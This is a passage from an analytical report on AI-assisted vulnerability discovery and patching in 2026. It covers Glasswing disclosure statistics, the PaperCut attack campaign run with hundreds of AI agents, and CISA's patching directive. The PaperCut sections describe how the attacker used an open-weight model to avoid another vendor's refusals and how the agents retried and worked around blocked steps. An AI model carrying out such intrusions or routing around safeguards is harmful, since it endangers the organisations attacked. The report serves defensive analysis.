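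The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the excluded firms' monthly disclosures from the change in the partners' over the same months. The result is the effect of access if both groups would otherwise have grown in the same proportion. That assumption cannot be proved, but the two groups' disclosures moved together in the months before access, and repeating the analysis with a pretend launch date one year earlier showed no effect.

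The main estimate is that access raised a partner's disclosures by about 120%, or roughly 36 more flaws a month for a firm that used to publish 29. This estimate varies a good deal with the comparison used.

| Comparison | Rise in partners' disclosures |
|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms (main estimate) | about 120% |
| Chinese firms and nine Russian ones | about 120% |
| 27 larger Chinese technology firms only | about 90% |
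| Chinese firms, with a separate effect for Claude Opus 4.6 | about 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | about 40% |
| Pretend launch in April 2025 | none |

The Russian firms make no difference because they published only ten flaws between them in the whole period. The fourth row is more important because Chinese firms could not use any of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so part of the gap with them may have come from that earlier model. When Mosk allows for this, the effect of Mythos falls by about a third on the study's logarithmic scale but remains substantial. The fifth row is a tougher test in one way, since those firms could buy the best public US models, but it covers a short period. It stops in May, when the surge had barely started, because some of these firms may have joined in the June expansion. Oracle, one of the 26,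 went from 67 flaws a month in April and May to more than 700 over the summer.

Most of the extra flaws were worth finding. High-impact flaws rose two and a half times, and those that an attacker can use over a network without a login roughly doubled. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose as much as simpler ones. The partners' own staff found about 4 flaws a month per firm before access and 32 after. The typical wait between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days before access to 22 days after, so the companies were not just publishing a backlog of old flaws.

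Wider data show the same trend but do not establish its cause. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 large software organisations in June and about 2,500 in July, compared with an earlier monthly record of about 490. Some of that increase may come from more people looking for flaws.

### Did fixing slow down?

To measure how fast companies fix flaws, Mosk used data from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from independent researchers and reports them to the software's maker. Mosk counted repair time from the date the programme reported a flaw to the date it published its advisory, which comes after the fix. Because these reports come from outside the company, they are a good test of whether a large number of internal findings is crowding out other work.

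Fixing seems to have kept up with finding. The best estimate is that Glasswing partners became somewhat faster at fixing flaws than other vendors, though the uncertainty range includes a slowdown of up to about 13%. Linux distributions also kept up. Their median time to ship a fix for a partner's flaw stayed at one day after publication.

There are three reasons to be cautious about this result. First, "as fast as before" still means slow, because partners fixed only 28% of these reports within 90 days before they had access. Second, the sample is 658 flaws reported up to June, so it mostly misses the July peak, and the share fixed within 90 days is too noisy to support a conclusion. Third, and most important, a flaw enters this data only once somebody has fixed and published it. The roughly 50 initial partners told Anthropic in May that they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity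 flaws in a month, while the estimate for the 13 firms amounts to some 470 extra disclosures a month. The groups differ, so the two figures are only loosely comparable, but the gap is so large that many flaws must have been waiting to be fixed or published. Mosk accepts that repair capacity may be the limit for those flaws.

### Did attackers use the extra flaws?

Before access, attackers used 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. After access, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms, even though disclosures doubled and publishing a flaw tells attackers about it. The share of zero-days, flaws that attackers were already using on the day of publication, fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the 26 large non-Chinese firms.

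The falling share of exploited flaws does not show that defenders beat attackers to them, because the number exploited did not change. Across the partners, attackers used about 6.5 flaws a month within three months of publication, both before and after. If a company publishes 200 flaws instead of 100 and attackers use two either way, the share falls from 2% to 1%, but nobody is any safer from those two. Mosk acknowledges this and calls the fall suggestive. The Chinese comparison also rests on little data, with eight exploited flaws against the partners' 59, partly because researchers usually notice attacks on Chinese products months later.

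The figures do support the more modest conclusion that the additional flaws AI found were mostly ones attackers were not using, and that publishing them did not set off a wave of attacks in the first few months. The counts could still hide a moderate rise or fall in attacks. If finding flaws early does leave attackers with fewer zero-days, the effect should come later, because attackers had probably developed most of this year's zero-days before April.

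Figures from outside the programme look similar. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. They had used one of 126 published flaws from Glasswing, in the publishing platform Ghost. The total number of published flaws grew 45% from the previous half-year, while the number that attackers began using within a month stayed at about 200.

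Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, public exploit code for the partners' flaws grew roughly in step with disclosures. Attackers seem to have had more ready-made exploits than they could or wanted to use, which suggests that they faced a bottleneck too, perhaps in choosing targets and running operations. Most of this evidence predates the release of strong open-weight models in August, and those models could ease that bottleneck.

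### Who did not get the model

Independent researchers who report flaws to companies for a fee did not get Mythos, so they were competing with people who had it when they looked for flaws in partners' code. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers. After the launch, those who had worked only on partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other non-Chinese companies. Even among the 981 who had done more than half of their 2024 work on partners' code, the loss was small, about one flaw in that code per researcher every two years. Part of that loss may continue a decline that began before the launch.

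Mosk sees this as a benefit that spreads to companies without access. It probably is, if those companies can handle the reports. But a smaller vendor with two security engineers gets the extra findings without the partners' money or staff, so some of the repair burden may have shifted to vendors like that. Newcomers more than replaced the researchers who left, so the partners did not run short of outside help.

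The exclusion of Chinese firms also affects everyone else, because attackers build networks of infected machines from cheap routers like those made by Tenda and TOTOLINK. These two companies account for a large part of the Chinese flaws in the study, and nobody with Mythos Preview was responsible for fixing them. Mosk compares the policy to an export control set by a private company. Chinese firms had domestic models, but the best one that summer, GLM-5.2, scored 21.4 on ExploitBench, less than half of Mythos's score. The gap was short-lived, at least for those willing to run their own models, because GLM-5.3 became freely available within about five months of Glasswing's launch. A head start of that length helps companies that can find and fix flaws within those months much more than companies that still have a queue of unfixed flaws when it ends.

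### Why the two records differ

The most obvious difference is who does the repairs. Microsoft and Google pay large teams to check reports, write fixes and ship them on a fixed schedule, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, shows what an open-source project with staff can do. For a single release, it fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found, and in April it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources. It managed this because it had connected the model to its existing testing systems, which remove duplicates, track each bug and carry fixes through to release. Pesoli and colleagues conclude that scarce effort is moving from finding bugs towards this kind of review and release work.

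The same divide may appear in Mosk's own data. From the months before the launch to the summer, monthly disclosures rose from about 100 to 590 at Microsoft and from 70 to 670 at Google. At the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, they rose from 9 to 13 and then fell to 9.5. This is weak evidence because it comes from one organisation with small numbers, but the Linux Foundation is the partner that depends most on other people's maintainers.

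The two records also count different things. Anthropic's starts with suspected flaws and tracks them through each later stage, so it shows how many are waiting, including many reports that may never warrant a patch. Mosk's data start at publication, usually when a fix exists, so they omit flaws still awaiting publication. A company that found 1,000 flaws and promptly fixed 100 of them would look very good in Mosk's data and very bad in Anthropic's.

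Anthropic's selection widens the gap between the companies and the open-source projects. It invited companies that were already among the best prepared in the world, but it chose open-source projects because many other programs depend on them, whether or not they had anyone to answer the reports. The companies' results are therefore closer to a best case, and the open-source funnel is closer to what an ordinary project can expect when someone else uses a strong model to search its code for vulnerabilities. Neither record shows how widely the fixes were installed. Anthropic warns that a patch in the source code may not be widely installed, and Mosk's data end when the vendor or distribution ships the fix.

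### Patches written by AI

If repair is the slow part, AI could write the patches as well. DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. The finalists built systems that had to find and fix flaws in large open-source programs without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 of the flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43, so fixing came fairly close to keeping up with finding. But automatic tests judged the patches, and the later experiment by the winners, Team Atlanta, showed that such tests let many wrong patches through.

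Companies appear to have patched flaws faster, though their results are reported in less detail. Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, went on sale to business customers in the spring of 2026. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, according to Anthropic. That is about 100 a day, compared with roughly three a day for the open-source findings over the following months. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies owning the code they fix. A company can approve a patch to its own code the same afternoon, while an open-source fix requires a private report, a volunteer's spare time and a coordinated release.

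The 2,100 patches made in three weeks are strong evidence that writing the fix is no longer the hard part when the person who reviews it also owns the code. However, Anthropic sells the product, and it did not say how many flaws the tool had found in total, how serious the patched ones were, or how many patches later had to be redone. Customers also presumably began with the easy ones.

AI patching reduces r in the cost formula but barely changes t. Maintainers still have to read a change written by a stranger's model, decide whether it breaks anything and take responsibility for it. A good patch with a test attached speeds this up, but a plausible patch that turns out to be wrong makes it slower than having no patch at all. By June, many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches, and Anthropic said then that it was talking to other organisations about reviewing and patching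 open-source flaws on a much larger scale. Up to early November, the rate at which maintainers patched its findings had not risen.

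## The PaperCut attacks of 2026: a race to install a patch

The PaperCut attacks of late August 2026 show that attackers can still break into many servers after a program's maker releases a fix. PaperCut is a program that schools, universities and companies use to manage and charge for printing. Its maker, also called PaperCut, released a first patch within 17 hours of the first report of a break-in. In the six days after that patch, an attacker using hundreds of AI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into at least 440 PaperCut servers.

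The affected products, PaperCut NG and MF, are print servers that run on the customer's own machines. They usually connect to the directory that holds all the organisation's user accounts, and on Windows they run with the highest privileges by default. An intruder who takes over the print server may therefore be able to reach the rest of the organisation's systems.

### Three patches in five days

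At 9:42 on the morning of 27 August, Australian time, a customer in education told PaperCut that someone seemed to have broken into its server. According to the chief executive's account in PaperCut's *Behind the scenes* (2026), staff first suspected an old flaw the customer had failed to patch, but the logs pointed to one they had never seen. Huntress' *PaperCut Actively Exploited* (2026) dates an attack on one of its own customers to 26 August, when the two flaws involved were still zero-days. One let a stranger change the server's settings without logging in, and the other let anyone who controlled those settings run programs on the machine.

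PaperCut warned customers the same day and told them to block access to their servers from the public internet. To release a patch quickly, it skipped its usual manual tests on real printers. According to PaperCut's log (2026), the first patch, for versions 25 and 26 only, came out at 16:10 UTC on 27 August. The next day, researchers at the security firm watchTowr found a way around it, and PaperCut released a second patch, which it extended to version 24 that evening. A third followed on 1 September. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) warned that customers who had installed only the first or second patch were not fully protected.

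The early patches also broke single sign-on for some customers and, for others, the link between PaperCut and the database that matched card numbers to users. The third patch repaired both. The chief executive admits that asking customers to patch repeatedly is disruptive, but argues that waiting for a complete fix would have been riskier.

### From an empty folder to 440 servers

In early July, the security company GreyNoise (2026) began watching an internet address whose user was attacking network equipment from Palo Alto, Citrix and other makers. On 31 August the same user, who probably speaks Russian, started targeting PaperCut. The table shows GreyNoise's timeline alongside PaperCut's patches.

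| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since first patch |
|---|---|---|
| 27 Aug, 16:10 | First patch released | 0 |
| 28 Aug, 10:42 | Second patch released | 19 hours |
| 31 Aug, 14:44 | Attacker opens an empty workspace | 3 days 23 hours |
| 31 Aug, 15:54 | Attacker has exploits and is testing them | 4 days |
| 31 Aug, 18:39 | First break-in at a real target, in Australia | 4 days 2 hours |
| 31 Aug, 21:00 | Full control of that target's network | 4 days 5 hours |
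| 1 Sept, 08:22 | Third patch released | 4 days 16 hours |
| 1 Sept, 08:30 | Mass campaign starts | 4 days 16 hours |
| 2 Sept, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in | 6 days |

Once the mass campaign started, the agents entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end they had entered at least 440 servers. GreyNoise identified 395 victim organisations in 48 countries. Schools, universities and other educational bodies owned 204 of the 440 servers, which probably reflects who buys PaperCut more than deliberate targeting.

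The third patch came out eight minutes before the mass campaign began. Nobody could have installed it in time, so the race was to install one of the earlier, incomplete patches or take the server off the internet.

Defenders had four days mainly because this attacker had not started yet. The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first real break-in in under four hours, and to the mass campaign in less than 18 hours, including a long gap overnight. An attacker who started when the first patch appeared and worked at the same pace would have launched the mass campaign on the morning of 28 August, before the second patch existed. When writing an exploit takes only hours, the exposure window depends mostly on when an attacker starts and when the owner finishes patching.

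Other attackers started earlier. *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day* reports that watchTowr's decoy servers recorded their first exploitation on 30 August. Early the next day, an attacker's first attempt on one decoy failed because of a bug. The attacker returned 52 minutes later with a working version, and a person then spent several minutes reading files by hand. This all happened before GreyNoise's attacker had opened a workspace, but it involved one server rather than hundreds.

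### What the AI contributed

The agents ran inside Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents, but used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights. OpenAI's safeguards on its own models therefore did not affect the campaign.

An earlier campaign shows why an attacker might choose this arrangement. Unit 42 (2026), the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, recovered a session from May in which an agent running on a DeepSeek model looked for targets and attacked them. The attacker had also set up Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, but used neither for attacks. OpenAI's safeguards had refused requests, and the company eventually disabled a linked account. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the agent tried more than 460 targets and broke into none unaided. A person working by hand compromised the three confirmed victims.

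Less than four months later, the PaperCut campaign did far better. A better model may have helped, but PaperCut was also an easier target, because its flaws could be exploited without a password on a widely installed product with a standard setup.

The attacker also left a folder of working files open to the public, which Blackpoint describes in *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*. The files included notes the agent kept for its next session on what it had finished, what was blocking it and what to try next. By 1 September the campaign tool had 517 targets queued. It could work on up to 200 at once and retry failures up to 100 times.

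The project sorted 291 failed targets by cause so that the next attempt could address each problem. One version of the tool missed servers that accepted only encrypted connections, and a change to the code let it complete the attack on eight more. When security software blocked one way of collecting passwords, the project recorded the obstacle in its notes and later versions tried another way. Ordinary scripts can run in parallel and retry automatically, but reading the failures and rewriting the code used to take up a skilled person's day. Blackpoint thinks that saving this labour was the AI's main contribution, since the techniques themselves were familiar.

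It is harder to say how much the AI sped up development of the exploit. The agent worked out the exploit partly by comparing the patched and unpatched programs, which fits Project Zero's argument that a patch reveals a flaw almost immediately. But Rapid7 had published a technical description by then, and a public tool for testing the flaws was available by the same day. The attacker searched for public exploits at the start and later used that tool when its own method proved unreliable. A competent criminal without AI could also have had a working exploit on 31 August. Running it against hundreds of networks, each with its own quirks, would have been much harder alone. In Mosk's Glasswing data, attackers seemed to have more exploits than they could use, and the PaperCut campaign suggests that AI is starting to remove the limit on how many they can use.

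GreyNoise told SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026) that the agents did the overwhelming majority of the tasks on their own, with a handful of apparent human interruptions. Blackpoint is more cautious, saying it recovered no evidence that an AI chose and compromised hundreds of targets without a person. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, beginning with Russia and China, but GreyNoise could not say why 20 of the 440 servers were in eight of those countries.

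### How many owners would have had to act

There seems to be no public day-by-day count of exposed and patched PaperCut servers, so it is hard to tell how close the race was. The best single figure comes from Field Effect's *PaperCut NG/MF Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Chained in Active Attacks* (2026), which reported about 1,000 servers reachable from the internet on 31 August. That figure is probably about right, because the attacker's own list that day had 1,005 addresses.

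If the attacker entered 440 of roughly 1,000 servers, at most 56% were safe four to six days after the first patch, and some of those were safe only because the attack failed for other reasons. But the scan missed servers that owners had already taken off the internet, so the share of all owners who acted in time was somewhat higher.

This simplified estimate assumes that the attacker got into every unprotected server on the list. Halving the damage to 220 servers would have required 78% of the listed servers to be safe when the campaign began, and limiting it to 100 would have required 90%. Reaching 56% by then was already fast compared with the older patching figures in Lohn and Jackson's model.

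The first patch came out on a Thursday, around midday in New York, and the mass campaign began before dawn there on the following Tuesday. Because of the weekend, American administrators had about two and a half working days to install the patch, and administrators in England, where that Monday was a public holiday, had one. The US government gave federal agencies until 14 September (Trickest, 2026) to deal with the flaws, 12 days after the campaign's last recorded break-in.

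Many owners had no patch to install. Huntress was tracking about 2,500 PaperCut installations, and 47% of them ran version 23 or older, for which PaperCut never made a patch. Those owners had to upgrade to a newer version, which is a bigger job than installing a patch, and PaperCut offered temporary licences so that owners with expired ones could upgrade without delay. If the exposed servers had the same mix of versions, about 470 of them had no patch available, more than the number this attacker entered. Nobody has published which versions the victims were running, so it is unclear how many of them had no patch available.

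Blocking outside access was quicker than either, and it worked for every version. Field Effect notes that PaperCut does not need to be reachable from the public internet for normal use, but servers often are because of remote administration or an old decision. An owner who followed the advice of 27 August and changed a firewall rule was safe from this attacker without a patch, unless the attacker already had access to the internal network. The 440 servers are therefore only partly evidence of slow deployment. They also show that several hundred organisations did not see the warning, did not act on it, or could not do without outside access.

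### The same software in 2023

Attackers had exploited different flaws in the same PaperCut server program three years earlier. PaperCut released the patch in March 2023, and attacks began in mid-April. After they began, a security firm that looked after about 1,000 Windows machines with PaperCut found that roughly 900 were still unpatched. Close to 1,700 PaperCut servers were easy to find on the internet at the time. Field Effect says researchers later linked the attacks to criminals working with the Clop and LockBit ransomware groups.

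The gap between patch and mass attack thus shrank from about five weeks to less than five days. AI is only one possible reason. In 2023 the patch came out with no known attacks and drew little attention, whereas in 2026 every other attacker could learn from the warning that someone was already using the flaws, and so knew where to look.

Owners also installed the patch faster than in 2023. Defenders appear to have improved a great deal, though less than attackers did. In 2023 about nine in ten of that firm's machines lacked the patch weeks after its release, while in 2026 perhaps half of the exposed servers were safe within five days. The two groups differ, since many of the 2023 machines were probably not reachable from outside and their owners had less reason to hurry. Still, PaperCut had added emergency notices inside the product after 2023, and in 2026 it used them and also called customers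 who looked exposed.

The chief executive took a different lesson from 2023, that the first attacker is not always the worst. Much of the damage that year came later, once details were public and more groups joined in, some of them working for governments. PaperCut therefore kept its early messages in 2026 short, but this gained little time. In the days that followed, watchTowr counted more than 1,000 attempts against its decoys, and PaperCut reported more sophisticated behavior from the second wave of intruders than from the first. By 10 September new reports had slowed considerably, and most customers had patched or put the server behind a firewall.

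Some owners never fully patch their servers. Patch Day Alert's *PaperCut's other bug just became a ransomware vector again* describes a ransomware group that went back to one of the 2023 flaws. Owners who had installed the full upgrade in 2023 were safe, but some had applied only a workaround for the more serious flaw and assumed that was enough. The number of PaperCut servers on the public internet has fallen slowly, from about 1,700 in April 2023 to over 1,100 in mid-2025 and about 1,000 in August 2026. The mid-2025 count comes from the non-profit Shadowserver, as reported by Dataconomy. The counts may use different methods, but they show no sign that owners stopped putting servers on the public internet after the 2023 attacks.

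### Why 440 break-ins led to 12 takeovers

An attacker who wants to steal data or demand a ransom has more to do after getting into a print server. GreyNoise recorded how far the intruder got.

| Stage reached | Number | Share of servers entered |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the server | 440 | 100% |
| Took login details | 280 | 64% |
| Took system or domain secrets | 147 | 33% |
| Gained full control of the organisation's Windows network | 12 | 3% |

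The last row does not necessarily show that good internal defences worked. GreyNoise says that hardening still matters against AI-enabled attackers, and some evidence supports this. Cloudflare's web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests before they reach the server, stopped the attacker at one site. In Blackpoint's files, security software stopped some steps, and 19 attempts to create an administrator account failed because Windows denied access.

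Much of the drop-off, though, had nothing to do with defence. GreyNoise found delays of several days between entry and full control, and attributed them to the attacker not following up. Where the attacker did gain full control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes, and at one American high school it took seven. The timeline appears to place 8 of the 12 takeovers in the first hour of the mass campaign, when the agents had entered 78 organisations, a rate of about 10%. The hundreds of servers entered later added only three or four more, a rate of about 1%. The attacker probably put its effort into entering more servers and left most of the follow-up for later, since the later organisations are unlikely to have been ten times better defended.

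Blackpoint's files complicate this a little, because the project's notes from 3 September listed 398 systems that were still candidates for work on the wider network and classed 367 of them as failed or incomplete. So the agents had tried many of these systems and got stuck. The label covers both networks that resisted and jobs that nobody had finished, and no public source separates the two.

The 12 takeovers are more useful for understanding defence than the 428 servers where the attacker got no further. GreyNoise found three ways the intruder gained full control. Some print servers held the passwords of powerful accounts. Some organisations had not patched two Windows flaws from 2021. In some cases the print server also controlled the whole network, or ran under an account with that level of power, so the first break-in was enough. None of these routes depended on a new flaw, and the owners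 could have closed each one years before. Dividing the network into separate segments, or running the print server under a less privileged account, would have made the PaperCut break-in far less serious.

The outcome for the other 383 named organisations was still unknown when GreyNoise stopped watching. The attacker may have meant to sell access to others or come back later. The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) quotes a Blackpoint analyst who could not confirm the campaign's goal. watchTowr warns that the hidden access tools it found survive a patch, so an organisation that patched on 3 September may still have had an intruder on its server. PaperCut advises anyone who suspects a break-in to wipe the server and rebuild it from a clean backup.

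### One careless attacker

Almost everything known about this campaign comes from one attacker's infrastructure, which three companies examined. GreyNoise supplied the timeline and victim counts, Blackpoint read the attacker's notes, and in October the security firm Hunt.io published *Inside a PaperCut Attacker’s AI Toolkit*, based on three open folders on the same server. The companies agree on the main story, but because they studied the same attacker, their reports are not independent evidence of how attackers now behave.

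Their numbers also measure different things. Hunt.io found 2,165 logged attempts, only five confirmed interactive sessions, and 45 targets that still gave the attacker a working route into the victim's internal network when the firm copied the files. These counts suggest a much smaller campaign than 440 break-ins, though the logs on one server may be incomplete. GreyNoise's figures are slightly inconsistent. Its timeline says the attacker took full control of the first victim, in Australia, but its table of victims by country shows no such case there, so the true total may be 13 or more. PaperCut says it has not independently checked the technical indicators that outside researchers published.

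The larger problem is selection bias. The record is so detailed because this attacker left their working folders open to anyone who looked. If a more careful attacker had used the same tools, investigators would have found some compromised print servers and had no way to tell that AI agents were involved. The case is good evidence that one person or small group can now break into hundreds of organisations within a week of a patch, but we can learn little from it about how many others are doing the same or how much better the competent ones are.

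## The US federal patching directive of 2026: how fast fixes are installed

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires US federal civilian agencies to fix security flaws by deadlines based on risk. They must fix flaws as dangerous as PaperCut's within three days. Owners of PaperCut servers had less than five days between the first patch and the mass attack. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines, so there are no results yet. The directive replaces one from 2021, and there is some evidence on whether that one made agencies patch faster.

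### The 2021 directive and its catalogue

In November 2021 CISA started the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a public list of flaws that attackers have used. Under CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a flaw goes on the list if it has an official identifier, reliable evidence of real attacks, and a clear remedy such as an update. Civilian agencies normally had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its identifier dated from before 2021. CISA granted no waivers, and an agency that could not update a machine in time had to isolate it or take it off the network.

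The list was meant to save effort. Attackers had used fewer than 4% of known flaws, so an agency that patched by severity score alone would spend most of its time on flaws nobody was attacking.

In practice CISA varied the deadlines. In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, a study for the security-ratings company Bitsight, Edwards (2024) found that from the spring of 2022 CISA gave most new entries three weeks and a few one week. Those with one week were nearly twice as likely as the others to be used in ransomware attacks. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

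### Four questions and sixteen deadlines

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline on four factors: whether the vulnerability is in the catalogue, whether outsiders can reach the machine from the internet, whether an attacker can automate every step of the exploit, and whether success gives the attacker total or only partial control. CISA publishes its answers for all of these except reachability, which each agency has to work out for itself.

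The directive's deadlines depend on four yes-or-no questions, which give sixteen combinations. *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (Netzer, 2026), written for a vendor of vulnerability-management software, lists the deadline for each.

| Machine and flaw | Automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Not automatable, partial control |
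|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the internet, in the catalogue | 3 days + check | 3 days | 3 days + check | 14 days |
| Exposed, not in the catalogue | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Internal, in the catalogue | 3 days + check | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Internal, not in the catalogue | 60 days | 60 days | next upgrade | next upgrade |

Netzer's copy of the table mislabels the second row as catalogued flaws. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) confirms that an exposed machine can have a three-day deadline before CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue. "Check" means looking for signs that an intruder has already got in. "Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which could be years away.

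The second row matters most for getting ahead of attackers. CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has exploited it, so a deadline that depends on the catalogue can protect only later victims. Agencies now have to act on dangerous unlisted flaws in exposed machines without waiting for evidence of an attack. BOD 26-04 also replaces CISA's 2019 directive on serious flaws in internet-facing systems.

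Deadlines also change with circumstances. If an agency takes a server off the public internet, the deadline for fixing a flaw that allows automated, total control lengthens from three days to 60, unless the flaw is in the catalogue. Catalogued flaws keep the three-day deadline, presumably because an attacker already inside the network could use them just as easily.

CISA began using the new scheme before December. In August, according to ComplianceHub (2026), it gave agencies three days to fix a flaw in NetScaler remote-access equipment and two weeks to fix a 2015 Linux flaw that helps only an attacker who is already on the machine. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a Tuesday, in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, that CISA had given agencies a few days to fix a set of flaws in PHP, the language behind much of the web.

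### Looking for intruders before patching

Patching a vulnerability does not remove attackers who have already used it to get in, as watchTowr warned about PaperCut. In the three cells marked "check", agencies must therefore find out whether a machine was compromised before it was patched (CISA, 2026). The 2021 directive had no such requirement.

The order of work matters because installing a patch often requires a restart, which wipes the machine's memory and with it some of the best evidence of a break-in. Inside Government Contracts, a blog of the law firm Covington, summarises CISA's guidance, which counts the hours from when the flaw enters the catalogue. Within two hours, an agency should decide whether the flaw needs a check and call in a response team. By hour 24, it should have collected the evidence that a shutdown would destroy and then installed the patch. Analysts look for stolen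 data and hidden access during the second day, and the agency writes up the findings during the third.

So the patch itself has a one-day target, and the rest of the three days is for investigation. Collecting evidence first also leaves the machine vulnerable for some hours longer, unless the agency disconnects it. For a small agency, the investigation may well be the harder part, since forensic work is less routine than patching. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) lists the investigation among the main challenges, along with the deadlines.

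### Who has to comply

The directive binds civilian agencies of the federal executive branch. It excludes national security systems and some systems run by the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. Contractors must comply only if their contracts require it, although CISA told agencies to review those contracts. Netzer says cloud providers authorised to serve the government must also comply, but Covington's lawyers expect the requirements to reach those providers later, through contracts or the authorisation scheme.

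The directive does not apply to most critical infrastructure. City water utilities, private hospitals and pipeline companies face no penalty if they don't follow the table, though CISA "strongly encouraged" operators like these to do so, according to AFCEA, a defence-technology association.

The electricity sector has its own mandatory rule, which allows much more time. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes security standards for the power grid, and regulators can fine utilities that break them. Under its standard CIP-007, operators of the more important grid control systems must review newly released patches at least once every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to either install the patches that apply or write a dated plan for reducing the risk in some other way. Even if attackers are already using a flaw, a utility can legally leave a patch released the day after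 a review uninstalled for about 70 days, or longer with a plan.

A grid controller should not be reachable from the internet, so it is fairer to compare the 70 days with the directive's 14 days for most catalogued flaws on internal machines, which is still a fivefold difference. But the grid rule carries fines, and the 2021 directive carried none. The plan also gives utilities a lawful way to handle equipment they cannot safely restart, which is important when that equipment is running a substation.

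### How fast organisations actually patch

CISA justified the new directive partly with figures from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The table combines figures from Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* and CyberScoop.

| Verizon's measure | Previous edition | 2026 edition |
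|---|---|---|
| Breaches that began with an exploited flaw | 20% | 31% |
| Breaches that began with stolen credentials | 22% | 13% |
| Catalogued flaws that organisations fixed completely | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a complete fix | 32 days | 43 days |

The patching figures cover more than 13,000 organisations. Until this edition, stolen passwords and other credentials had been the most common way for attackers to get in throughout the report's 19-year history. The figures for how attackers got in are shares of all breaches, so they do not show by themselves how much the number of exploit-based breaches grew.

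Organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws, so the median flaw did not get a complete fix. The 43-day median in the table presumably covers only the flaws that they finished fixing. If so, patching was slower overall than that figure suggests.

Organisations probably did not put less effort into patching. The median organisation faced 11 catalogued flaws in the earlier year and about 50% more in the later one, according to CyberScoop and the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. Fixing 38% of 11 flaws means about four fixes, and so does fixing 26% of 16 or 17. This estimate is crude because it multiplies a median by an overall share, but it is what Faghani's queue would produce if repair staff were already working at full capacity and more flaws came in.

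A larger set of records also shows fixes slowing down, but it differs on output. Verizon's patching data came partly from the security company Qualys, which contributed more than a billion patching records from four years, according to *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026). Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* reports that the volume of critical flaws in those records grew 6.5-fold, while the shares still open after a week and after a month rose. If the volume grew that much, staff must have closed far more items than before. Qualys counts records, though, so some of the growth may come from new customers and bigger networks.

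Verizon's researchers thought attackers might already be using AI to find and exploit more flaws. But CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that they put more weight on organisations' growing inability to keep up with patching. The timing supports their view, since the period the report covers ended six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Installing fixes was already a bottleneck before flaws became easy to find, and none of these figures include the surge of 2026.

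### How an average can be negative

People who favour short deadlines also cite the mean time to exploit, the average gap between the release of a patch and the first known attack. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, put it at 63 days for 2018–19 and minus seven days for 2025. Qualys also gives minus seven.

A few long-running zero-days can pull the average time from patch to first attack below zero, because an attack that comes before the patch counts as a negative number of days. Suppose attackers first used four flaws 1, 2, 5 and 10 days after the patch, and a fifth 53 days before it. The mean is minus seven days, but the median is plus two.

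The mean also covers only exploited flaws and leaves out the great majority, which are never exploited, so it does not show that attackers reach a typical flaw a week before its patch. Installing patches faster would not prevent the attacks that produce negative times to exploit, because they happen before a patch is available.

Most of the fall came before AI agents could have contributed much. Mandiant's mean was already down to five days in 2023, which accounts for 58 of the 70 days. According to CISA's text for the 2021 directive, attackers used 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days. The typical exploited flaw was thus already under attack within about two days when Mandiant's average was still measured in weeks. Much of the later fall in the average probably reflects more zero-days and fewer very slow exploits, with little change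 in the median.

Qualys uses similar data to argue that defenders cannot keep up with attackers by patching faster, and instead recommends automation, which it sells. In its sample of 52 prominent flaws with complete timelines, organisations fixed 88% of the flaws more slowly than attackers exploited them, and attackers had working exploits for half of the flaws before disclosure. But flaws often become prominent because attackers exploited them early, so this sample overstates how often attackers act before organisations can patch.

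### Did the 2021 deadlines work?

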